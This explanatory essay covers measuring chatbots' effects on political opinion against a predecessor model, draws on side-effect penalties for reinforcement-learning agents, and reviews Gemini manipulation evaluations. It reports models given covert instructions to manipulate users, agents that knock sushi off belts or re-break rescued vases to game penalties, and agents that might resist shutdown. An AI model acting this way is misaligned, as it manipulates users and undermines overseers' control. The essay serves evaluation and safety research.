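# Measuring each AI model's effect on opinion against its predecessor, and the cumulative drift this can hide

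## What it means to measure an AI model's effect on opinion

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer political questions for some users, and the answers can change what those users believe. Developers often replace these models, and an obvious way to judge a new one is to compare it with its predecessor. If the two affect opinion by about the same amount, little seems to have changed.

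Suppose 40 percent of a country supports some policy. A developer releases ten models one after another, and each raises support by one percentage point above the level its predecessor left. After every release, the developer compares the new model with the previous one, finds a one-point difference and reports "little change". All ten reports are accurate, but support is now at 50 percent, and none of them mentions the ten-point rise because nobody compared current support with the original 40 percent. A similar method in research on AI side effects, the stepwise inaction baseline, compares each action of an agent with doing nothing at that step.

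### The choice of baseline

An opinion effect is the difference a model makes to what people believe, compared with a stated baseline, meaning the state or condition against which someone measures the change. In the simplest case it is a subtraction:

opinion effect = average opinion with the model − average opinion under the baseline

No one can observe the same person in both conditions at once, so experimenters usually assign people randomly to one or the other and compare the group averages. The experimenter chooses what goes into the second term, and two reasonable choices can give different answers from the same data.

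In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 UK residents research two of four political topics, some with a chatbot and some with a search engine, and used the other two topics as controls. Researching a topic moved people towards progressive statements and away from conservative ones compared with not researching it, with an estimate of 0.23 in the study's statistical model (95 percent interval 0.13 to 0.33). Using a chatbot instead of internet search added 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16), which is indistinguishable from zero. The study therefore detected an effect of chatbot research on political views when the comparison was no research, but not when it was internet search.

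A model's measured effect also depends on how persuasive the baseline is. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal of winning people over to one side of a question. Their baseline group instead read cards that argued for a side. On public policy, among people who started out on the opposing side, 232 of 508 (46 percent) switched sides after talking with a model that had no instruction to manipulate, compared with 174 of 553 (31 percent) after reading the cards. On health supplements, the figures were 197 of 484 (41 percent) for the model and 234 of 505 (46 percent) for the cards. The model did better than the cards on policy and slightly worse on supplements, but its rate differed by only five points between the two domains, while the cards' rate differed by fifteen. Akbulut and colleagues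 acknowledge that more effective baselines may explain part of the difference between domains.

A baseline can also be another model. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* describes an experiment with three versions of ChatGPT: a base model, one with a liberal bias and one with a conservative bias. Both Democrats and Republicans leaned towards the bias of the version they talked to, compared with people who used the base model. This comparison measures the effect of the added bias, but not any effect the base model itself had on its users' opinions.

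### Units, standard error and power

Researchers report opinion effects in several units, and the same effect can look large in one and small in another.

A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. If support goes from 40 to 41 percent, it has risen by one percentage point, which is a relative increase of 2.5 percent.

A standard deviation measures how widely opinions spread around their average, so an effect in standard deviations is a shift relative to that spread. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. The other participants used an unmodified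 chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. That conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the middle to a position ahead of about 64 percent of people. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the open conversation had an effect of 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion had an effect of 1 point.

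An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, where the odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. In the DeepMind policy experiment, the odds of crossing over were 232 to 276 with the model and 174 to 379 with the cards, which gives an odds ratio of 1.83. The share who crossed over was 46 percent with the model and 31 percent with the cards, a bit under one and a half times as high, so a ratio of 1.83 does not mean that 83 percent more people changed sides. An odds ratio also doesn't show the starting share. If 2 percent of people hold a view, an odds ratio of 1.83 would raise that to only 3.6 percent.

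All of these numbers come from samples of people assigned to groups at random, so each is off by some amount due to chance. The standard error is the typical size of that error. As a rule of thumb, the true value lies within two standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time. The one-point effect in the covert experiment was estimated from 2,566 people with a standard error of 1.36 points, so the plausible range is −1.6 to 3.7 points. One point is the best estimate, but the data are also consistent with no effect or a three-point effect.

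Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. By the usual convention (80 percent power, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm), an effect must be about 2.8 standard errors to count as reliably detectable, which here means roughly 3.8 points. A study with this standard error would detect a true shift of one point about one time in nine. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, reliably detecting a one-point shift on this question would take something like 37,000 people. If each of the developer's ten releases shifted opinion by one point, each comparison with a few thousand participants would most likely find "no significant difference".

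Better questions make effects on opinion somewhat easier to detect. When Velez and colleagues averaged three questions on graded scales, the covert effect was just large enough to pass their preregistered one-sided test.

### Text, conversations and populations

A model's political influence can mean how its answers lean, how much a conversation with it changes someone's mind, or where a whole population's opinion ends up. A result about one of these does not establish the others.

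Output slant is the direction in which a model's answers lean, measured from the text alone. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) measures how much emphasis a model gives to different arguments on a contested topic. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions* reports a simpler test by the Washington Post, in which OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80 percent of the time, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. Tests like these need no human participants, so a developer can repeat them at every release. But slant depends on how the user words the question. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) swapped one politically loaded term for another while keeping the question the same. Models with downloadable weights switched sides in 16.9 percent of matched pairs, and closed models in 4.2 percent.

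Features of the text also don't reliably predict what readers will come to believe. In the policy experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's responses when its instructions called for them and in 8.8 percent when they didn't. The two versions changed people's minds at rates too close to distinguish.

Measuring how a conversation changes beliefs requires human subjects. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked people about public benefits for undocumented immigrants, chiefly help with college costs, after a chatbot had argued in favour. Support was 0.363 points higher on a five-point scale than among people who had watched an unrelated video. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, note that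 the experimenter randomises only the chatbot or its instructions, while the participant helps shape the conversation. They imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both meet a chatbot set up to be rude. The therapist calms it down and the troll escalates. Random assignment therefore measures the effect of being sent to that chatbot, averaged over the conversations that followed, and not the effect of rudeness. A developer comparing releases often wants this average, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a particular argument.

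Estimating the effect on a population also requires knowing how many people have such conversations. Chen and colleagues point out that persuasion requires people to receive a message and then accept it, and experiments that pay people to chat guarantee that they receive it. In the covert field experiment, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants in that group never encountered the subject. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, 13 percent of eligible UK voters used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. If those conversations had raised a party's support by five points among the people who had them, and affected nobody else, its support across the electorate would have risen by about two-thirds of a point.

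A shift that small can still flip an election. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* quotes Naaman, whose team tested biased writing suggestions, on how few votes that takes: "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The calculation also leaves out people who never use a chatbot but hear its arguments from a friend who does. An experiment that compares users with non-users misses this spread because the arguments reach both groups.

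Measuring the effect on a population directly is harder still. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) uses online comments from before ChatGPT's release to gauge the size of changes in slant. Among those comments, a change of 0.003 on the paper's scale is enough to move a typical liberal-leaning comment from the fifth decile to the third. Such studies have to separate AI's effect from that of everything else that has happened since late 2022. They also observe what people post, which may not be what people think, particularly if a chatbot drafted the post.

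### Current effect and cumulative drift

The current effect is the change in opinion caused by using the present model compared with using no AI. Cumulative drift is the total change in a population's opinions caused by all AI models so far, compared with a world without them. A good measurement of the current effect does not necessarily give the cumulative drift.

A model's current effect can differ from the cumulative drift, because people may keep an opinion after the developer has retired the model that shaped it. Suppose model A raises support for a policy from 40 to 45 percent, and the people it persuaded stay persuaded. The developer then replaces A with model B, which changes nobody's mind. If an experimenter takes B away from a random half of its users, support is 45 percent in both halves. B's current effect is zero but the drift is five points, and no experiment on B alone, however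 large, can detect that drift. The opposite can also happen. If a new model shifts opinion against an old one's lasting influence, its current effect may be sizeable while the total drift is near zero.

Something like the first case has happened on social media. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points. Among those who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off lowered that share by only one point, which could easily be due to chance. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after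 it was switched off. A researcher who had tested only switching the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no political effect. Chatbots keep no list of followed accounts, so the mechanism may not carry over, but anyone who tests a chatbot by taking it away could make the same mistake.

### Unintended effects and ordinary learning

None of this requires anyone to have meant to persuade. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two historical events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's version and others read one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, factually accurate and written without any political instruction. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), GPT-4o's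 readers averaged 3.57 on related issues and Wikipedia's 3.47, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. In AI safety, a side effect is a change that a system makes to its surroundings while doing some other job, and this looks like one: the job was to summarise history. (The baseline matters here again. Wikipedia may have a lean of its own, so the result places GPT-4o to the liberal side of Wikipedia, not of the truth.)

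Some shifts in opinion are desirable. In the UK experiments by Luettgau and colleagues, people who researched a topic came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can examine and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses the person's reasoning. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that supplies facts for a sound medical decision with one that frightens the user into a bad decision.

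An opinion effect doesn't separate the two. A five-point shift counts the same whether good evidence or fear produced it, and a model that left every false belief unchanged would score zero. The history summaries are hard to classify even with this distinction. Their facts were right and only the framing differed, so a reader who became friendlier to strikes may have learned something about strikes or may have adopted GPT-4o's emphasis, and a difference of 0.1 doesn't show which.

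## The stepwise inaction baseline in research on side effects

Designers of AI agents face the same choice of baseline, and their test environments are small enough to show exactly what each choice leads to. An agent in this research is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, a number that the designer attaches to the outcomes they want. If the designer rewards an agent only for crossing a room quickly, it will knock over a vase that stands in its way. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would also need one for lamps and for whatever else the next room contains.

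Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried a general penalty for changing the environment instead. At every step, their agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here t is the step number, sₜ is the state of the environment at step t, and aₜ is the action the agent takes at that step. The task reward, r(sₜ, aₜ), is the agent's reward for doing its job. The action produces a new state, sₜ₊₁. The designer compares this with a baseline state, s′ₜ₊₁, and the deviation measure d gives the distance between the two as a number. β (beta) is a positive number that sets how heavily deviation counts against the task reward. With a task reward of 50, a β of 10 and a deviation of 0.3, the agent's total reward is 47.

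The penalty discourages side effects without forbidding them. An agent whose job is to make an omelette has to break eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking them. Walking through the vase saves the agent only a few steps, so the penalty outweighs the benefit.

### Measuring the deviation

The designer can choose the baseline state and the deviation measure separately, and either choice can go wrong on its own.

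The simplest measure that Krakovna and colleagues tested, unreachability, is the difficulty of reaching the baseline state from the current state. It hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than the penalty for breaking one.

They proposed relative reachability to fix this. It measures lost options. For every state the environment could be in, the designer's program works out how easily the agent could get there from the baseline state and how easily from the current state. If the current state is worse, the difference counts as a loss; otherwise it counts as zero. The deviation is the average loss:

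d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = average over all states s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. In the discounted version it is 0.99ᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route, so a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. In the undiscounted version it is 1 if the agent can ever get from x to y and 0 if it can't. If breaking a vase makes 30 out of 100 states permanently unreachable, the undiscounted deviation is 0.3. A related measure, attainable utility, tracks how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals.

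In one test environment, changing the baseline did not fix a bad deviation measure, which shows why the two choices need separate attention. A box blocks the agent's way. The agent can take the quickest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the original arrangement, so the unreachability measure gives both routes the maximum penalty. Under every baseline, agents with that measure pushed the box into the corner, while agents with relative reachability or attainable utility pushed it to the right.

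### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline compares the present with the world as it was before the agent began. This works well when only the agent changes its surroundings. To show what happens otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues built a sushi restaurant on a grid. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which doesn't involve the sushi. Once the customer has eaten, however, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains sushi, as the starting state did. The agent is penalized for that loss, and can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. This is called interference, because the agent prevents a change it did not cause, which the baseline would count as impact.

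The initial inaction baseline removes the problem by comparing the present with the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal adds nothing to the deviation.

The inaction baseline creates a different problem, which the researchers demonstrated with a vase on the same kind of belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, which earns a reward of 50. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, a rescued vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 per step for the fifteen steps that remain. An agent that leaves the vase in safety finishes with 47, while one that collects the reward, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break finishes with nearly 50. Undoing an effect in this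 way to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the current state of the world with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it receives the penalty for that change once, at the same step as the reward. From the next step on, "doing nothing" means leaving the vase where it now is, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The agent also has no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer eats it whether or not the agent acts at any given step.

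Krakovna and colleagues trained the agents for 10,000 episodes on each environment and averaged the scores over 20 runs, scoring the desired behaviour 1 and the undesired behaviour 0. With discounted relative reachability as the deviation measure, the agents behaved as follows.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Knocks the sushi off | Leaves the rescued vase in safety |
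| Initial inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Puts the vase back and lets it break |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the rescued vase in safety |

Three penalties failed completely. Relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline scored 0 on the sushi, and discounted relative reachability with initial inaction scored 0 on the vase. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best, so weakening the penalty within that range would not have helped. Knocking the sushi off took no extra steps, and the vase environment gave no negative reward for movement, so even a small penalty could change what the agent did. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi and 0.98 on the vase, so the penalties caused the bad behaviour.

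There were two exceptions. With the unreachability measure and the starting-state baseline, the agent left the sushi alone, but only because it could never get back to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and couldn't affect its choices. The initial inaction baseline also passed the vase test when the measure was undiscounted and counted only losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it closes off no states and leaves nothing to offset. Still, a designer who also wanted to discourage reversible changes needed the stepwise baseline, and in 2018 it looked like the best choice.

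### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Suppose the agent drops a vase from a tall building at step 1 and the vase hits the ground at step 5. Just after step 1, the vase is in mid-air, while in the baseline it is still in the agent's hands, but it is intact in both. At step 5 the vase is in pieces. The baseline at step 5 is a world in which the agent dropped the vase earlier and then did nothing at the latest step, so the vase is in pieces there too and the deviation is zero. The breakage never shows up as a difference in any single comparison, because whatever the agent has already set in motion becomes part of the reference for its next action, much as a released model becomes the reference for its successor.

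The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. For the dropped vase it works like this:

1. Take the state that the action has just produced, with the vase in the air.
2. Take the stepwise baseline state, with the vase in the agent's hands.
3. Run both forward in a simulator while the agent does nothing. In one future the vase breaks four steps later, and in the other it stays whole.
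4. Compare the two futures and charge the difference to the action that caused it.

Turner and his co-authors compared the futures at a single later moment, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every future step. A difference k steps ahead gets the weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor below 1, and these weights add up to 1. The agent is now penalized when it lets go of the vase. With γ at 0.9, a breakage four steps away counts for 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of an immediate one.

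Rollouts need a model that predicts what will happen when the agent stops acting. The researchers gave their agents a perfect model, which is possible on a small grid and much harder elsewhere. Another difficulty is that the simulated agent never acts again. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that jumps. The simulation includes the jump but gives the agent no chance to plan its landing. The paper suggests simulating what the agent would actually do next, for instance by using its current policy (its rule for choosing actions).

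### The open door and the red light

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argued in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that rollouts still miss some delayed effects. In their example, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The obvious thing to do is to close the door on the way out.

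The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. When the agent opens it, the rollout predicts a broken vase, and the agent is penalized. This penalty is the same whether or not the agent later closes the door. Once the agent is outside with the door open, the vase will break if it does nothing. The vase will also break if the agent walks to the store, so walking there matches the baseline and adds no penalty. Closing the door would save the vase, but it takes an extra step and would not undo any of the earlier penalty.

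In the initial inaction baseline, the agent never left home, so the door is shut and the vase is whole. Leaving the door open takes the agent further from that baseline than closing it does, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting on the forum LessWrong as Vika, 2020) gives a version with higher stakes. An agent drives along a straight road and earns its reward on arrival. It has to accelerate to get moving, and the car then rolls at a constant speed if the agent does nothing. There is a red light ahead and a pedestrian in the road. The rollout at the start predicts the collision, so the agent is penalized for accelerating, whether or not it would later have braked. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is what happens if the agent does nothing, so the collision incurs no further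 penalty. The agent would probably be penalized for braking, because that departs from the baseline.

### Undoing the right effects

Closing the door, braking at the light and putting the vase back on the conveyor belt are all forms of offsetting, because in each case the agent undoes something it did earlier. The stepwise baseline discourages all three because it takes every past action as given, which is also why it misses harm those actions have yet to cause. A designer who uses it to prevent bad offsetting loses some of the penalty on delayed effects. Going back to the initial inaction baseline restores that penalty but allows bad offsetting again. The starting-state baseline avoids this trade-off only by bringing back interference.

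For Krakovna, whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. Saving the vase on the belt was the purpose of the first task, so the agent should leave the vase intact. In the other example, the agent opened the door only to get to the store, so it should close the door afterward.

The 2020 paper recommends the initial inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to protect the effects that belong to the task. In the conveyor-belt example, the designer would give a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for the rescue. If the penalty for the remaining deviation is 0.2 per step, the agent gets a net 0.8 per step for keeping the vase safe, and nothing once it has put the vase back and the vase has broken. The paper also found on the sushi belt that comparing with inaction from the start prevents interference.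 Its agents earned an extra reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks. Without a baseline, a version that estimated this reward with a neural network interfered with the sushi an average of 0.64 times per episode. When Krakovna and colleagues counted only tasks that would still have been possible had the agent done nothing, the rate fell to 0.05.

Lindner and colleagues doubt that the reward can be relied on to stop an agent from undoing its work. A reward large enough to do that may also make the agent ignore the harm its work does. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna for the podcast AXRP (2021), raised a related problem. If an agent finds a cure for cancer, people live longer and do many things they otherwise wouldn't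 have done, and no designer can list those consequences in advance. Krakovna agreed that this is difficult and said she was unsure how to handle it.

Her post also describes a hybrid baseline for designers who can't write such a reward. It starts as the initial inaction baseline and resets whenever the agent receives a task reward. On the conveyor belt, the agent receives the reward when it lifts the vase off, so the comparison restarts from a world where the vase is safe, and the agent has no reason to put it back. On the trip to the store, the agent receives no reward until it gets there, so its actions on the way are still compared with a world where the door is closed. After each reset, the program simulates inaction onwards from the new starting point. The method also needs rollouts at each reset and at the end of the task, because otherwise harm already under way would become part of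 the new baseline.

The method works only if rewards are rare and are given only when a task is actually complete. Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning, and each of those would trigger a reset. With a reward at every step, the hybrid would become the stepwise baseline. In the interview, Krakovna called this kind of resetting "a bit hacky".

### What happens by default and what should happen

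A commenter on Krakovna's post, adamShimi, asked whether the baseline should reflect a judgement about which outcomes are good. In some examples the default outcome is fine and the agent should leave it alone, while in others the default outcome is that a pedestrian dies. Krakovna replied that it should not. A baseline describes "what happens by default", whether or not that is good, in order to filter out changes the agent didn't cause. If someone dies while an agent is switched off in a warehouse, the death is terrible but is not part of the agent's impact. To specify what should happen, people would have to supply their preferences for each environment, and impact penalties are meant to avoid most of that work.

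The answer is convincing for an agent that hasn't acted yet, but less so for one in the middle of a job, whose earlier actions may have partly created the default. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed this in 2018, using the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, and then even the initial inaction baseline contains a crash. They conclude that the baseline should represent a safe policy, which contradicts the position in the 2020 paper that it should represent the default, safe or not.

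In the same discussion, Turner suggested a middle option, which was to train a simpler, "dumber" policy and use it as the baseline instead of doing nothing. For the car, this might be a policy that just follows the road. The penalty would then measure what the more capable agent changes compared with ordinary driving, and spilled coffee would count again. This brings back some of the judgement Krakovna wanted to leave out, because someone has to decide what the simple policy should learn. Turner was also wary of comparing each outcome with the current state, because an agent that is running now would treat its own shutdown as a large change and try to prevent it.

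### How far back to compare

By the time of the interview with AXRP, Krakovna no longer favoured the stepwise baseline, but she wasn't satisfied with initial inaction either. The longer an agent acts, the more the real world differs from the one in which it never acted, and the less relevant the comparison becomes. She thought a good baseline might not exist and designers might have to settle for one that is "not too bad in practice".

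Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a limited window as a middle ground. The agent chooses a plan for the next stretch of time, and the baseline is inaction from the start of that stretch. Within the window, the agent has a reason to tidy up after itself, for instance by closing the door. It has no reason to reverse things it did long ago. Reversing them could do serious harm, because people have since made decisions that depend on them. The drawback is that any effect arriving after the window closes goes uncounted.

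Another approach keeps a baseline throughout but changes what it penalizes. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) penalizes the agent at each step for the change in its distance from the baseline. Without discounting, moving from a distance of 0 to 1, then 2, then 3 adds a penalty of 1 each time, for a total of 3, the same as moving straight from 0 to 3. Moving from 0 to 2 adds 2, and returning to 0 subtracts 2. The intermediate distances cancel, and Griffin and colleagues prove that the total depends only on the agent's final impact. Splitting a large change into many small steps therefore doesn't reduce the penalty. However, subtracting the penalty when the agent returns to the baseline also gives it a reason to offset its effects, and the formula treats closing a door the agent left open the same as undoing its rescue of a vase.

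Chance events complicate all of these comparisons. For example, if a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase on one day in ten, the 2020 paper holds that the agent's effect should be compared with what would have happened on that particular day, because an average over all days would count the vase as one-tenth broken. This is easy in a simulator, which can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities averaged over outside disturbances, following earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. They argue that almost any action in a chaotic environment changes the exact course of events, so a comparison with one particular course would penalize the agent for chance differences, such as those in the weather.

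In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, a reply to Krakovna's post, Armstrong also argues that an agent with a stepwise penalty can have different preferences from its future self. It would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later.

The stepwise baseline is still used despite these problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it for an agent that imagines the consequences of its actions before taking them, because it avoids penalizing the same action repeatedly and doesn't penalize doing nothing. The same two advantages made it attractive in 2018, and the door example is consistent with both.

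More recent work on catastrophic risk instead uses a baseline without the agent. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define baseline value as the value, by the designer's own preferences, of the future in which nobody deploys the agent. Anything below it counts as detrimental, so the baseline separates benefit from harm, which Krakovna's default was never meant to do. The comparison starts from the "contemporary state", the state of the world when the agent becomes available, so the baseline already includes anything that earlier agents have changed by then.

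## Comparing each model with its predecessor

The prior-model baseline compares a new model with the version it replaces. With random assignment to one model or the other, the opinion effect is:

Δₙ = Y(Mₙ) − Y(Mₙ₋₁)

Mₙ is the new model, Mₙ₋₁ is the old one, and Y is the average opinion of the people who used a given model. Both groups come from the population just before the new model's release, so both have already been exposed to every earlier model. If support for a policy is 46 percent among people who used the new model and 45 percent among people who used the old one, Δₙ is one percentage point.

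The current effect has a different second term, the average opinion of similar people who used no AI:

Cₙ = Y(Mₙ) − Y(no AI)

Suppose that average is 40 percent. The new model's current effect is then six points, and the old model's effect on the same population is five. Δₙ is the difference between the two, so the five points the models share cancel out.

### Releases as actions

The prior-model baseline corresponds closely to the stepwise inaction baseline.

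| Stepwise inaction baseline | Prior-model baseline |
|---|---|
| The agent's latest action | The release of the new model |
| Doing nothing at that step | Leaving the old model in service |
| The state before the action, with everything the agent has already changed | A population that has already used the earlier models |
| The difference between the two resulting states | The difference in opinion between users of the new model and users of the old one |

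The analogy fails in some places, because an agent that does nothing on a grid adds no new influence at that step, but an old model left in service keeps answering questions, and its answers may be persuasive. Suppose the old model moves its users five points towards a policy. Δₙ is then zero if the new model also moves them five points, and minus five if it moves nobody. A developer who insisted on small differences between releases would approve a new model with the same slant and question a neutral one.

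The old model is more like the "dumber" policy that Turner suggested as a baseline than like inaction, because it does the same job as the new model, usually less well. But Turner's policy could stay the same for as long as the agent worked, while the developer's baseline changes with every release.

A developer also isn't maximizing a formula in which β sets the penalty for a one-point shift in opinion, so the comparison doesn't automatically push the developer towards the tricks that trained agents found, such as putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. But the formula has the advantage that its penalties add up. An agent that departs from its baseline ten times is penalized ten times, and each penalty reduces its total reward. A developer who compares each release only with the last one keeps no running total of the shifts.

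### The case for using the old model

The best reason to use the prior-model baseline is that it fits the developer's decision. Shortly before a release, the realistic options are often to replace the old model or keep it, and people will go on using a chatbot either way. In the example above, the new model moves opinion by six points compared with no AI, but cancelling the release would prevent only one of those points, because the old model would still produce the other five. Since those five points occur under both options, they give the developer no reason to prefer either.

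Comparing a model with its predecessor also makes a problem easier to trace. If the new model shifts opinion more than the old one did, the cause must be something that changed between them, and the developer has a record of those changes.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is also practical. The old model is still running, so an experimenter can test both in the same week, with the same questions, on people recruited in the same way. If a developer tested the old model in March and the new one in September, an election in between could change people's views, and the difference would look like an effect of the release. Testing two chatbots also keeps the format constant. When the alternative is a set of cards or a search engine, the two groups also differ in how much they type, how long they spend and whether anything answers their objections, and any of these might explain part of the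 result.

This argument is convincing when the developer can only choose between the old model and the new one. Often the developer could instead retrain the new model, change its standing instructions or limit what it does on political topics. The comparison is also much less useful to people who aren't choosing between versions. A legislator who wants to know how far chatbots move voters is mostly interested in the five points that cancel out in the comparison.

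### Gemini 3 Pro against flashcards and against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses both kinds of baseline in one experiment. The Frontier Safety Framework is the company's procedure for judging whether a model could contribute to severe harm. For each type of harm, it sets a critical capability level, at which a model would pose a heightened risk without extra safeguards, and an alert threshold, which marks the point at which a model may reach that level before the next assessment. A model reaches the critical capability level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google describes this level as exploratory.

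The company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each participant gave a number for the direction and strength of their opinion on a topic.
2. One group had a conversation of several turns with a chatbot. Its instructions were to persuade the user to adopt a particular position, and they included manipulative techniques that it could choose to use. Google calls this the adversarial condition.
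3. The other group, the control condition, read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position.
4. Everyone rated their opinion again. The researchers also measured behaviour, meaning whether participants were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.
5. The researchers compared the chatbot users with the card readers and expressed the result as odds ratios.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had significantly more effect than the flashcards on most measures. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two models.

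In the same experiment, Gemini 3 Pro changed minds more effectively than flashcards but showed no detectable improvement over its predecessor. Google's summary includes both results, so readers can see that "no significant uplift versus prior models" describes a model that outperformed the flashcards. Without the flashcard result, the same words could easily have suggested that Gemini 3 Pro has little effect on opinion.

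Google also measured how often the models used manipulative cues, both in the logs of the human experiment and in simulated conversations where a second chatbot played a user with a decision to make. Gemini 3 Pro used the cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether it had instructions to manipulate the user or only to help the user decide. Google found no evidence that the extra cues made the model more effective.

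The comparison between the two models does not depend on how persuasive the flashcards were, although each model's odds ratio against the cards does. If one model has an odds ratio of 3 against a set of cards and another has 1.5 against the same set, the odds of a change of opinion are twice as high with the first model. Weaker cards would raise both ratios by the same factor, so the odds would still be twice as high with the first model.

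### How many people used each model

It is unclear how many people talked to each model. Google reports 610 participants in total, but the caption of its results chart gives 421 people in the adversarial condition and 189 in the control condition "for each model", which already adds up to 610. Two separate experiments of that size would have needed 1,220 people, or 1,031 if both models shared one control group of card readers. The stated total makes more sense if the 421 were split between the two models, with about 210 each, or fewer if some participants talked to the earlier versions of Gemini 3 Pro that Google also tested.

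The number of people per model affects how much we can conclude from finding no significant difference between the models. Suppose about 40 percent of people change sides after talking to either model. With 210 people per model, the gap would have to be about 13 percentage points for the study to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 421 per model, it would have to be about 9 points. A smaller increase would probably count as "no significant difference" in either case.

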